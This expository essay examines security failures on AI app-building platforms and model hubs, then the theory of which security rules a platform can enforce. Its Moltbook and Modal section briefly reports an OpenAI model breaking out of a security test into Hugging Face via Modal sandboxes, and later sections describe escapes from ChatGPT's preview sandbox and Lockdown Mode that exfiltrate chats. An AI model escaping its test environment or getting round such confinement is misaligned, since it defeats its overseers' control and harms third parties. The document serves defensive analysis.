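Palmer argues that Lovable's software produced the applications without adequate rules, and that many of its users had no idea they were exposing anything. (Replit, Palmer's employer at the time, also makes its customers responsible for the generated code.)

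The two positions concern different decisions. The customer has to decide who may see the claims, but Lovable can keep them hidden until then. A table with no rule is therefore mainly the platform's fault. A rule that opens the claims to the wrong people may be the customer's fault, but that is harder to argue if a model wrote the rule and the customer couldn't read it.

Supabase has since moved towards denying access by default. In a January 2026 review of its security work, Supabase (2026) called row-level security powerful but complex for developers new to it. Supabase's *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026) announced that new tables would no longer be reachable through the web interface unless somebody granted access. Supabase began applying the change to new projects by default on 30 May and scheduled it for existing projects on 30 October. It covers only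 new tables, so tables that were already open stay open. An AI agent that hits the resulting error may also add the grant itself, and the application then depends on its row-level security rules as before.

### Power Apps portals

Microsoft had the same argument in 2021 over Power Apps portals, a product unrelated to AI-written code. These portals are public websites that organizations assemble from ready-made parts around their own tables. By default, each table's permissions kept anonymous visitors out, but those permissions didn't apply to lists displaying the table's data unless the author turned on another setting. If the author left that setting off and enabled a data feed for a list, anyone could download the list's contents.

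*By Design* (2021), a report by the security company UpGuard, describes portals that exposed 38 million records in total. UpGuard notified the 47 organizations whose portals were affected. Indiana's contact-tracing data covered almost 750,000 people. At J.B. Hunt, a trucking company, more than 250,000 records contained what looked like Social Security numbers. Microsoft had exposed 332,000 of its own payroll contacts.

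Microsoft warned authors about the setting in its documentation, and several government bodies had reviewed their portals' security and missed the problem. If Microsoft's own staff also missed it, a warning in a manual is very unlikely to be enough for an office manager.

UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft on 24 June. Microsoft closed the case five days later, saying the behaviour was "by design". UpGuard then had to contact the portals' owners one at a time. American Airlines secured its data within four days. New York's transport authority took two weeks, partly because UpGuard struggled to reach anyone who could act.

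Microsoft later released a tool for finding open lists and turned the permissions on by default for new portals. UpGuard accepts that the problem wasn't strictly a software vulnerability, but argues that a company should change its product when so many customers make the same mistake. The argument seems right, and it applies even more to AI platforms, whose customers usually know less about databases than the people who built these portals.

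Leaks continued under the safer default, because a default can make up for a missing rule but can't correct a wrong one. Costello (2024), in *Microsoft Power Pages*, describes exposures in the product's later version, where organizations had given the role for anonymous visitors too many permissions. One service provider for Britain's National Health Service exposed more than 1.1 million records this way, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Power Pages Misconfiguration Leads to Data Exposure*. Other sites gave broad access to logged-in users while letting anyone register. The expense application would have the same problem if a policy used `TO authenticated USING (true)` and the login page let strangers create accounts.

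### Moltbook and Modal

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that launched in early 2026, and its founder said that AI had written all of its code. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, reports that the site's browser code contained a public Supabase key and that the database had no rules restricting which rows the key could access. Anyone could read and change every table. The data included 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some conversations contained keys for OpenAI's services, so accounts outside Moltbook were also exposed.

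Wiz reported the flaw late on 31 January, and Moltbook closed it in four rounds over about three hours:

1. The first fix protected the tables of agents, their owners and site administrators.
2. The second protected messages, votes and notifications.
3. Wiz then found that strangers could still edit everyone's posts, and Moltbook blocked that.
4. Wiz found more exposed tables, one with over 29,000 email addresses, and Moltbook closed those too.

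Wiz traces the incident to a single configuration setting, but the repair was harder than changing one setting, because row rules apply to one table at a time and treat reading and writing separately. A security company checked each round of fixes for Moltbook's founder. Without that help, the founder might well have stopped after the first fix, with the private messages still exposed.

A wrong rule can also harm people outside the platform. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and applications, using sandboxes rented from Modal. Willison (2026), in *59 posts tagged “sandboxing”*, quotes Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, as saying that a customer had published an address where anyone could run code in the customer's sandboxes, and that Modal's own isolation had held. Bubna is describing his own company's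 product, but his account is plausible. Isolation protects the platform's other customers from code in a sandbox, but without egress control that code can still attack everyone else on the internet.

### Base44's login

Base44 is an application builder that Wix, a website company, had recently bought. Its customers built internal chatbots and personnel systems with it, among other things. They could restrict an application to invited people who logged in through their own company's single sign-on, which gives access to all of a company's systems with one login.

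In July 2025, Wiz discovered that strangers could get into private Base44 applications. The platform's endpoints for registering new users by email didn't check whether an application was private. They required only the application's identifier, which was visible in its web address. A stranger could register, confirm an email address and then log in. Wiz confirmed the problem on several companies' applications.

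The owners had chosen the right setting, and the generated code may have had no flaws. The bound E(P, u) ⊆ G(a, u) could have held throughout, because the platform had accepted the stranger as a valid user *u*. A check in the application, such as comparing each visitor's email address with a staff list, could still have helped. This is a reason to keep some redundant checks in generated code even on a good platform.

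Wiz reported the flaw on 9 July and verified the fix the next day. Base44 now checks the application's privacy setting before it registers anyone. The fix covered every application at once, and no customer had to do anything. Wix told Wiz that it had found no evidence of abuse. Base44 was slightly more cautious in its published statement, saying that it had found none "so far" and that the investigation was continuing.

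### The single point of failure

Wiz concludes from this incident that one flaw in a central part of such a platform, like the login, endangers every application on it, because they all share the vendor's infrastructure. This is a serious objection to platform enforcement, and a little arithmetic helps in judging it.

Suppose a platform hosts N applications. If each has its own login, let p be the probability that a given login is broken on a given day, independently of the others. If they all share the platform's login, let q be the probability that it is broken. The average number of exposed applications is Np with separate logins and Nq with the shared one, so the shared login does better on average whenever

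q < p.

The standard deviations are very different, √(Np(1−p)) with separate logins and N√(q(1−q)) with the shared one. If 10% of separate logins are broken across 10,000 applications, they expose 1,000 applications every day, give or take 30. If the shared login fails on one day in a hundred, it exposes all 10,000 applications on that day and none on the other 99, an average of 100 a day.

An office manager with one application should prefer the shared login, because it lowers the application's chance of being exposed on a given day from 10% to 1%. A government worried about thousands of companies losing data at once might prefer separate logins. Attackers also have more reason to look for a flaw that opens 10,000 applications than for one that opens a single expense tool, which probably makes each day of failure more harmful. But the vendor can spend far more on testing the shared login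 than any one owner could spend on testing their own.

Assuming that separate logins fail independently also understates their risk, because models tend to repeat their mistakes, as the replayed flaws showed. A model that writes the login for thousands of applications is also a single point of failure, and correcting the model wouldn't repair the applications it had already written.

### Platform flaws that stayed open

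Base44's repair within a day was unusually fast. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes a slower response to a flaw in Lovable's own platform in 2026. A researcher told Lovable on 3 March that anyone with a free account could see other users' profiles and public projects, including source code and database credentials. Lovable fixed this only for new projects and closed a follow-up report as a duplicate. Existing projects were still exposed 48 days after the first report. OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026) adds that chat histories and customer records were also exposed.

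Lovable first denied a data breach and pointed to the settings for public projects and unclear documentation. It later admitted that this explanation was inadequate. According to Techzine, users had assumed that others could see only their published applications. So a misleading setting may have caused part of the exposure. Users could have changed their projects' settings if they had understood them, but they couldn't have corrected Lovable's check.

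The mistakes behind platform flaws can be as simple as the ones models make. Base44's registration lacked one check. Tenable's *Microsoft Teams* describes another basic error, in Microsoft's own code for Power Apps. Inside the chat program Teams, Power Apps was supposed to load content only from a trusted Microsoft address, but it checked only the beginning of the address. An attacker could use an address on their own domain that began the same way and take over users' access to email and files. Professional programmers made both mistakes, so a platform's advantage can't depend on its authors never making elementary ones.

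### Applications on model hubs

Model hubs are sites where people publish AI models and small applications for trying them. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, examined 972,546 public applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope. People, rather than AI, may have written most of the code in these applications. The study is still relevant because the hubs, like platforms for AI-written software, run code from strangers and handle login, secrets and web addresses for it.

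On Hugging Face, the researchers found several flaws in the platform's own design:

- **Login tokens.** The platform issued tokens that gave access to private applications for 24 hours, and these stayed valid after the application was gone. An attacker could register a name, obtain a token and delete the account. If a company later took the same name, the old token would open its private application.
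- **Logs.** The website showed an application's logs only to its developer, but the service behind the website gave the logs of any public application to anyone.
- **Web addresses.** The platform built each address by joining the user's name and the application's name with a hyphen. Since names can also contain hyphens, two different applications could end up with the same address. After a developer deleted an application, a stranger could claim its address and appear on any website that still embedded it.

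These flaws could affect far more applications than were clearly in danger. Nearly 439,000 applications had an address that a stranger could claim after a deletion. But the researchers found only 152 websites that embedded an application, and nine of those pointed to a deleted one that a stranger could replace. Their search covered only part of the web, so nine is a minimum. The token attack required guessing the names of future applications. About half of the organizations on Hugging Face shared a name with an organization on GitHub, but only 5% of those organizations' applications shared a name with one of their GitHub projects.

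The log flaw did more demonstrable damage. Many developers had followed Hugging Face's advice to keep passwords in its store for secrets. The store passed them to the application as readable settings, and some applications printed them to the log. The researchers' tool flagged 936 applications, and a manual check of 500 confirmed 94 leaks. If the others leaked at the same rate, the total would be about 176. An outbound worker like Cloudflare's would have kept the password out of the application, so the application couldn't have printed it. ModelScope avoided the problem by restricting the logs.

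Gu and colleagues also checked the three hubs for known weaknesses in the isolation between applications and found none. This matches the record of the serverless clouds. But users of the same application could share a container, and the hubs didn't clear temporary files from one user to the next.

Hugging Face fixed several of the flaws and paid the researchers $2,369. The log flaw was still open when the researchers wrote to the developers of affected applications, so they couldn't mention it. They sent 643 emails about mistakes in individual applications. They also reported 27 applications with backdoors, which let an attacker in later. The hubs had removed only eight of these by publication. Another 139,475 applications used old versions of Gradio, a library for building web pages. Flaws in those versions can let strangers run code. Many of these applications may not be exploitable in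 practice, but their developers would have to update the library in each one separately.

### ChatGPT's HTML previews

ChatGPT can write a small web page and run it inside the conversation. The page runs in a restricted frame, like the browser part of a Cloudflare gadget, which is meant to stop its code from reading the user's conversations. In *Do the Math*, Goyal (October 2026) showed that an attacker's page could get around this restriction.

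The code in the frame could still send messages to the page around it, which is normal and safe if the receiver checks who sent them. ChatGPT's feature for drawing graphs loaded MathLive, a library for mathematical notation, into the main page. But MathLive let messages from any sender change the layout of its on-screen keyboard, and a layout could contain web-page code. A preview could therefore make MathLive insert a new frame into the main page without the original frame's restrictions. ChatGPT also limited which sites could supply scripts, but it allowed YouTube, and one of YouTube's services would return an attacker's text as a script.

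The attacker's code then ran as part of chatgpt.com. It could read the victim's private conversations, send them to another server and act in the victim's account. The victim only had to open a shared conversation while logged in.

As Goyal notes, the preview never left its own frame. MathLive did the damage, much as confused deputies in Java's library had acted on behalf of applets. Graphs and previews each looked harmless, so a review of either feature alone would probably have missed the problem. The trusted computing base for confining previews included every library in the main page that accepted messages. Gadgets also send messages to a page outside their frame, so that page should contain as little other code as possible.

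Parameter Labs, where Goyal works, reported the flaw on 18 October, and OpenAI confirmed it three days later, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026). OpenAI fixed it on 26 October, and users didn't have to install anything. The company paid $5,000 for the report. In *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, Willison (2026) thought this was a bit cheap for such a serious flaw.

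Researchers at Check Point, a security company, had found a different way out of the same previews. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains that ChatGPT blocked direct attempts to open new windows, but code in a nested frame could still open one without the sandbox's restrictions. This also bypassed Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits outgoing requests to prevent data leaks. OpenAI fixed this flaw on 18 September, about a month before it learned of the other one.

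### Reach and repair

| Incident | What failed | Reach | Who could repair it | Time to repair after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable sites, 2025 | Missing or wrong row rules | 170 sites found | Each owner, with Lovable responsible for defaults | No common end date |
| Power Apps portals, 2021 | A setting that ignored permissions | 47 organizations notified | Each owner, with Microsoft responsible for defaults | Four days to two weeks in the cases above |
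| Moltbook, 2026 | No row rules | One site | Its founder | About three hours |
| Base44, 2025 | The platform's registration check | Potentially every private application | Base44 | Within 24 hours |
| Lovable's platform, 2026 | The check on other users' projects | Thousands of projects | Lovable | Still open for old projects after 48 days |
| Hugging Face logs, 2026 | The check on who reads logs | Every public application on the hub | Hugging Face | Still open when the researchers wrote to developers |
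| ChatGPT previews, October 2026 | A trusted library's message check | Any logged-in user who opened the link | OpenAI | Eight days |

Platform flaws reached far more applications, as expected from Wiz's argument, but the companies weren't consistently faster or slower at repairing them than owners were at repairing wrong rules. Moltbook's founder was faster than any of the companies. A company's fix covers every customer, including those who never hear about the problem. With a wrong rule, somebody has to find and contact each owner, who then has to understand the message and write a better rule.

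A bad default has the disadvantages of both a broken platform and a wrong rule, because it affects many customers at once and has to be fixed separately for each. Dozens of organizations exposed their data because of one design decision Microsoft made about its lists. Changing the default later protected new portals, but somebody still had to repair each old one. Lovable's missing row rules followed the same pattern. Choosing safe defaults before an AI platform has customers therefore takes far less work than correcting them later.

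### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

These incidents can't be used to estimate how often platforms fail compared with the code they replace, because they include only flaws that somebody found and chose to publish. Nobody reports how many platforms researchers tested without finding a flaw, and companies can quietly fix flaws that their own staff discover. Researchers also pick popular targets, and a company that pays for reports will probably receive more of them. A platform with no published flaws may be very secure, or researchers may not have examined it.

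Scans of many sites can give a failure rate because the total is known, but the rates are hard to compare. Palmer found inadequate rules on 10.3% of sites in 2025, while Symbiotic Security's 2026 scan found whole tables open to strangers on under 4%. Row rules may have improved between the two scans, but Palmer also examined only Lovable's showcase and counted some functions as well as tables.

Customers often don't have the records needed to check whether anybody abused a flaw. Indiana's health department didn't know when somebody had downloaded its data, because Microsoft ran the portals and kept the access logs. The department needed those logs from Microsoft before it could confirm that only UpGuard had accessed the data. Wix investigated Base44's records itself, and outsiders can't check the result.

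The audit by Deng and colleagues gives a rough idea of p, the share of applications whose own login is broken. They found authentication failures in 51.5% of the applications, though not all of these would let a stranger straight in. A platform's login would do worse on average only if it were broken for much of the platform's life. This seems unlikely for a mature platform, but Base44 was new, and Wiz's report doesn't establish when the registration flaw began. If the flaw had been there since the launch, the login for private applications was broken every day until July 2025, and q was 1. A proper estimate of q would require vendors to publish how long each flaw was open and how many applications it affected, including the flaws they found themselves.

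## Which security decisions a platform can make in theory

Even a platform without bugs couldn't enforce every rule a company might want. A rule may depend on something the platform can't observe, or require an event the platform can't cause. Computer scientists worked out many of these limits before language models existed. Their results apply to AI-written code too, because they don't depend on who wrote the program.

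### What a monitor can stop

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt it before it takes a forbidden one. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way. Such a mechanism can use what the program has done so far in this run, but not what it will do next or would have done with different data.

Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules against some definite bad event. Call the set of allowed runs Γ. A rule is a safety property if every run σ outside Γ has some step i for which

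σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ for every continuation τ,

where σ[..i] stands for the first i steps. In other words, the violation happens at a particular moment, and nothing afterwards can undo it. "Ana must not see Ben's claims" is such a rule, because she breaks it when claim 1044 reaches her browser.

The rule can also depend on what the program has already done. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file, but it also has to detect every way of sending a message, some of which may be deep inside the system.

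The monitor still can't enforce some safety properties. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for a page" is violated at a definite moment, but the monitor can't prevent the violation because halting the program doesn't stop time from passing. It can enforce a limit counted in program steps, because halting the program stops the count. A platform can therefore guarantee that it will cut off a runaway program, but not that Ana will get an answer.

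### Making a required step happen

Suppose the company wants the application to pay every approved claim. There is never a point at which the application has definitely broken this rule, because the payment might still come tomorrow, and halting the program would only make payment less likely. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block everything the seller might do except deliver the service, but the seller can still comply by doing nothing.

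A monitor that can hold back a program's actions and release them later can enforce more policies than one that can only stop the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied such monitors in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. If every payment needs an entry in the audit log, the monitor can hold the payment order while the program continues as if the order had gone out. When the program writes the entry, the monitor releases both. If the program never writes the entry, the monitor never releases the payment. This fails for actions whose results the program needs straight away. For example, if the program needs a reply to an email before it can continue, the monitor has to send the email and can't take it back later.

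*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers a gate that must decide on each action immediately, before the action has an irreversible effect. Such a gate can't enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed. If it allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop one that would have been confirmed. Expense claims can usually wait in a queue for a day, so a platform for them can use a more powerful monitor that delays its decisions.

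The platform can also perform the required step itself. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) translates parts of the EU's data-protection law into rules that a program can enforce. It classifies events by whether the enforcing program can observe, prevent or cause them. The program can delete someone's data, for instance, if the system gives it a function for that. Similarly, the platform could call its own `payClaim` function for every approved claim without waiting for the generated code, but it can't make a manager look at a claim.

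Other rules depend on meaning. "Claims must be for business expenses" clearly forbids claiming personal expenses, but no database field records whether a dinner was really about business. A platform could have a language model judge each claim, but the model would make mistakes. Ray shows that for any given rate of missed violations, no rule using the same information can reduce the rate of wrongly blocked requests below a certain minimum. This trade-off holds only if blocking doesn't change what people submit next, but employees will probably reword claims that the model rejects.

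### The confused deputy

A monitor needs a record of whom a program is acting for, which ordinary permissions often don't provide. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, which also held the billing records, so the staff gave the compiler permission to write files there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

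The obvious repairs didn't work. The compiler couldn't block all writes to that directory, because some users had a legitimate reason to write there, and a list of sensitive files would need updating whenever somebody added one. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff later gave the compiler more permissions.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own permissions and its user's. The compiler had no way to specify which one the operating system should apply. In a capability system, the user passes the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler has a separate one for the statistics. A user without access to the billing file has no capability for that file and so cannot pass one to the compiler.

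The faulty export function is also a confused deputy, because it uses the application's authority to read Ben's claims for Ana. If it had only a storage object limited to Ana's claims, like the storage objects for Dynamic Workers, it would have no way to request claim 1044.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities don't prevent every confused deputy attack. They consider a program free of these attacks if, for each protected location, the attacker either can't influence what the program writes there or could have written the same thing directly. Capabilities keep the attacker from choosing the location, but the attacker can still influence the value if the program copies the attacker's input into a location that the program may write to.

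Suppose Ana edits her claim and adds a field called `approved_by`, with her manager's name, to the request. The generated code copies every field of the request into the claim's record. Ana has no capability for the approvals, but the code has one, so the write succeeds.

Rajani and colleagues show that a system can stop all such attacks by tracking where each value came from, including values that influenced it only through a condition in the code. Somebody then has to mark the exceptions, because some inputs are supposed to have an effect. For example, the amount Ana enters should determine what the company pays her, so the system can't stop her input from affecting the payment.

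### Proposing an effect and carrying it out

The design by Hu and colleagues takes the ability to act away from the generated code altogether. In their example, the operating system asks a disk driver to write eight blocks of data, starting at block 100:

1. The mediator receives the request and passes it to the AI-written driver.
2. The driver asks for the facts it needs, such as which places in the disk's queue are free. The mediator supplies them with a token that the driver can't forge.
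3. The driver proposes a command and returns the token.
4. The mediator checks that the token is current and unused, then compares the command with the original request. The location, length and source of the data must match. The driver may choose only the place in the queue.
5. If everything matches, the mediator sends the command to the disk and records the result.

If the driver proposes block 200, the mediator refuses in step 4 and the disk stays unchanged. Memory-protection hardware would miss this error because the data comes from a permitted place. The token also stops the driver from writing twice on one request.

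This is a position paper, so nobody knows yet how large or slow such a mediator would be.

The design also protects less when the generated code draws the page that people click on. The disk request comes from the operating system, and the driver can't alter it. In the expense application, however, the model might attach the approval function to the button labelled "Reject". A manager who clicks it would then send a request to approve, and the mediator would find that the request matches the proposal.

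To close this gap, the platform would need to show its own confirmation, such as "Approve claim 1043 for $6,200?", outside the frame where the generated page runs. It should probably show these confirmations only for approvals and payments, so that people don't get used to clicking through them.

### Six conditions for a mediator

Hu and colleagues list six conditions that the system has to meet for a mediator to work. In plain words:

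1. **Legibility.** The mediator can tell from a single effect which operation it belongs to.
2. **Observable inputs.** The mediator can see every fact that the rule depends on.
3. **Correlation.** The mediator can group the effects of one operation and put operations in order, even when several run at once.
4. **Completeness.** Nothing changes without going through the mediator.
5. **Known outcomes.** The mediator has a complete list of the results an effect can have.
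6. **Explicit durability.** Saving data so that it survives a crash is a separate step that the mediator can check.

The first three depend mainly on the level at which the mediator works. A disk command specifies what the disk should do, but not always what the file system is doing. When a file system writes to the part of a disk that lists a folder's contents, it may be creating a folder, deleting one or corrupting one. A mediator that received only those writes would have to reconstruct the file system's work to find out which.

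Web applications have the same problem. A write that changes a claim's `status` from 1 to 2 might be an approval, a rejection or a correction, and its meaning may change the next time the model rewrites the code. If the platform defines the `approveClaim` function, however, a call to `approveClaim(1043)` can only be an approval.

The last three conditions are engineering problems and apply to every rule. Completeness fails if the generated code has a second connection to the same database. Known outcomes are hard to guarantee for payments, because the accounting service may not answer. The platform then can't tell whether the payment went through, and if it tries again, it may pay Ana twice. Durability is the easiest of the three, since databases already have an explicit step for saving a change permanently.

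### The expense rules one by one

The table applies the first three conditions to the six rules.

| Rule | Can the platform recognise the operation? | Facts the check needs | Do grouping and order matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff must log in | Yes, the rule covers every request | The visitor's identity | No |
| Employees see their own claims | Yes, as a read of the claims table | Identity, and an owner field that the code can't forge | No |
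| Managers approve the claims of people who report to them | Only if approval is a separate operation | Identity, owner and reporting lines | Slightly, because reporting lines can change |
| Nobody approves their own claim | Only if approval is a separate operation | Identity and owner | No |
| A claim over $5,000 needs two approvals | Only if approval and payment are separate operations | The amount, and who has already approved | Yes, because edits and approvals can overlap |
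| Everyone sees the monthly average | Yes, if the platform calculates it | All the month's claims, and the averages already shown | Yes, because two harmless answers can combine |

Login needs only an identity, so a platform can enforce it for applications it has no other information about.

The second rule also needs a reliable owner for each claim. With row-level security, the platform can require every new claim to belong to the person who files it:

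```sql
CREATE POLICY file_own_claims ON claims
  FOR INSERT WITH CHECK (employee_id = current_employee());
```

The platform must also stop the code from changing a claim's owner later, or the rule against approving one's own claim would fail too. The code could assign a manager's claim to Ana, record the manager's approval and then change the owner back. The approval would satisfy the rule because the manager didn't own the claim at the time.

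The platform can enforce the third and fourth rules only if it recognises approval as an operation. One version of the application may record approvals in the `status` column, and the next in a new table that no rule covers. This is Schneider's problem of finding every way to send a message. The platform can avoid it by storing approvals itself and having `payClaim` check only those. Even if the generated code wrongly displays a claim as "approved", `payClaim` will not pay it without an approval stored by the platform.

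Even then, the platform catches only the conflicts of interest that appear in its data. Ana might pay for a team dinner and submit the bill to a manager who ate there, which the platform would miss if it had no record of who attended. In *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, Nash and Poland (1990) discuss conflicts that depend on what a record is about, and think it would be very difficult for a standard product to predict them.

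### Counting approvals

To enforce a rule that two different people must approve something, a platform has to store who has already acted on it. Nash and Poland describe a purchasing department in which staff enter invoices, verify them and authorise payment. Fixed roles would be too strict, because a supervisor may step in to verify a particularly complex invoice. But the same supervisor may not also authorise that invoice. Nash and Poland propose attaching a label to each invoice that records who carried out each step. Before allowing a step, the system checks that the person's name isn't already on the label. *VIGIL* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, with access rules that can refer to the order of earlier actions.

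For the expense application, let A(c) be the set of people who have approved claim c. The platform accepts an approval from person u only if

u ≠ owner(c) and owner(c) reports to u,

and it pays the claim only if A(c) contains at least one person, or at least two when the amount is over $5,000. Because A(c) is a set, a manager who clicks twice still counts once.

Writing the company's rules this way exposes a conflict. If Ana reports to only one manager, A(c) can never contain two people, and the company can never pay her large claims. It presumably wants a more senior manager to give the second approval, but nobody wrote that down. The platform would enforce the faulty rules as written, but the mistake is easy to find in two short conditions. An AI writing the code might have guessed at the missing rule without anyone noticing.

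Ana could also file a claim for $4,000, wait for her manager's approval and then edit it to $40,000. Nash and Poland's system clears the names from the label when somebody changes the data, so the invoice has to go through the approval steps again. The platform must also prevent edits between the check and the payment. The mediator in the disk example does this by handling one command at a time and rechecking the facts just before it acts.

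Ana could also split a $6,000 purchase into two claims of $3,000. A platform can't easily tell that the two claims belong together, but it could require a second approval once her claims for the month exceed $5,000 in total. Ray uses a similar rule, a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, as an example of what a gate can enforce. That limit needs only a counter for each recipient and day, and a clock that the code can't change.

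Rules can also be so strict that people get around them. Nash and Poland note that if only one authorised person is in the office at lunchtime and the rules stop all work, people will borrow each other's passwords. They suggest letting a second person repeat an earlier step and take responsibility for it, so that the first person can do the later one. An expense platform needs a similar arrangement for when managers are on holiday.

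### What two averages reveal

The monthly average can expose one person's claim even when the platform has correctly allowed every access. Suppose ten claims average $200, and an hour later eleven claims average $260. If Ana knows that Ben filed the new claim, she can calculate

11 × $260 − 10 × $200 = $860.

OpenDP's *Differencing Attack* demonstrates the same method with income data from California. OpenDP assumes that the attacker knows how many people are in the database and the average income of all but one of them. The attacker can then calculate that person's income from the overall average.

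A monitor that checks one request at a time allows these requests because each average is permitted. Remembering earlier requests doesn't fully solve the problem, as Schneider explains. Whether Ana learns Ben's amount depends on what she would have seen if his claim had been different, and a monitor can observe only what actually happened. So the monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that also blocks some harmless requests.

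The company could, for example, publish one average after each month ends, and only if enough people filed claims. Ana could no longer compare the figures from before and after Ben's claim. But if she knew the total of everyone else's claims, she could still work out his. Differential privacy, which OpenDP's example goes on to introduce, adds random noise to the result so that no single person changes it much. With only a few dozen claims, enough noise to hide one large claim might make the average useless.

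The generated code could also undo these precautions by offering averages for each department, because Ana could work out individual claims by comparing results for overlapping groups. The platform therefore has to calculate the average itself and control which groups people can request. Information-flow control would keep individual claims from leaking by other routes, but the trusted function that releases the average would still need these limits.

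### Has the platform become the application?

The platform can enforce all six rules only if it stores owners, amounts, reporting lines and approvals, and defines what approval and payment mean. That is a large part of an expense application, so a sceptic could reasonably say that the company has written the important half by hand and let a model write the rest.

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) give this objection a theoretical basis in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. They argue that a lower layer can't fully provide some functions, because those functions can be complete and correct only with the application's knowledge. For example, a network that removes duplicate messages will still deliver a request twice if an impatient user sends it again, because it treats the two requests as different messages. Similarly, if Ana files the same taxi receipt twice, a general platform treats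 the filings as two valid claims.

Partial protection can also create false confidence. At MIT, the network checked data for errors each time it travelled between machines, so programmers assumed that file transfers were reliable. But one machine sometimes swapped two bytes while copying data in its own memory, about once in every million bytes. These errors corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old printouts. An office manager who hears that the platform "handles security" may likewise stop checking the rules it doesn't handle.

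But Saltzer and colleagues were mostly discussing applications built to work correctly. They make an exception for programs that might be faulty or hostile, writing that the network may need to encrypt all traffic itself so that these programs can't send out readable data. Unchecked AI-written code falls under this exception.

The trusted part of a system can be small. Nash and Poland describe the RGL250, a sealed, hand-held unit that banks used to authorise payment instructions. Several thousand were in use by 1990. Each instruction needed a code, which the device produced only after one officer from a "green" team and one from a "yellow" team had approved the instruction. The receiving branch would reject an instruction without a valid code, so the device could enforce two approvals without taking over the rest of the bank's software.

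The expense platform could work similarly. It would control approvals and payment, while the generated code provided the forms, search, charts, reminders and spreadsheet exports. Most change requests will probably concern the generated code. The company would write the rules once and keep them short enough to review. Nobody would have to check them again when the model rewrote the application.

Separate rules also make reviewing easier, as long as they are prohibitions. Schneider points out that several monitors together enforce all of their rules, so adding another prohibition can't weaken the existing ones. Adding a rule that grants access can. PostgreSQL's ordinary row policies make a row visible if any one of them allows it, so a new policy can expose rows that a careful old one kept hidden. A platform should therefore let an AI agent add prohibitions more freely than permissions.

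The objection is strongest for applications whose rules change as often as their screens. If the office manager asks for a new approval procedure every week and a model writes it each time, the company has unread rules instead of unread code. Hu and colleagues suggest a similar test for their own design: if the mediator grows along with the code it controls, the boundary is in the wrong place.

### Wrong results and denial of service

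Access rules don't ensure that a permitted result is correct. The generated code may add dollars to euros in a chart, or leave the last page of claims out of an export. A manager may approve a claim because the page shows $62 instead of $6,200. A manager who read the platform's own confirmation message would notice the wrong amount, but the company may still plan next year's budget from the faulty chart. The platform could calculate the most important figures itself, as with the monthly average, though each calculation adds code that somebody has to maintain.

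The code can also fail to act. If the claim form silently discards what Ana enters, no forbidden event takes place. The guarantee that Hu and colleagues propose doesn't cover this case, so they recommend deadlines, resource limits or a fallback. As a fallback, a platform that stores the claims and defines the approval function could provide its own plain page for filing and approving them. Employees could then get their money while the office manager asked the model to fix the form.

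Some harmful actions are within the user's rights. A function that tidies up old drafts might delete all of Ana's claims while she is logged in, and the ownership rule would allow it. The platform can undo the deletion if it keeps earlier versions of each record. It can't undo a payment or an email, so it could hold those for an hour in case somebody wants to cancel them.
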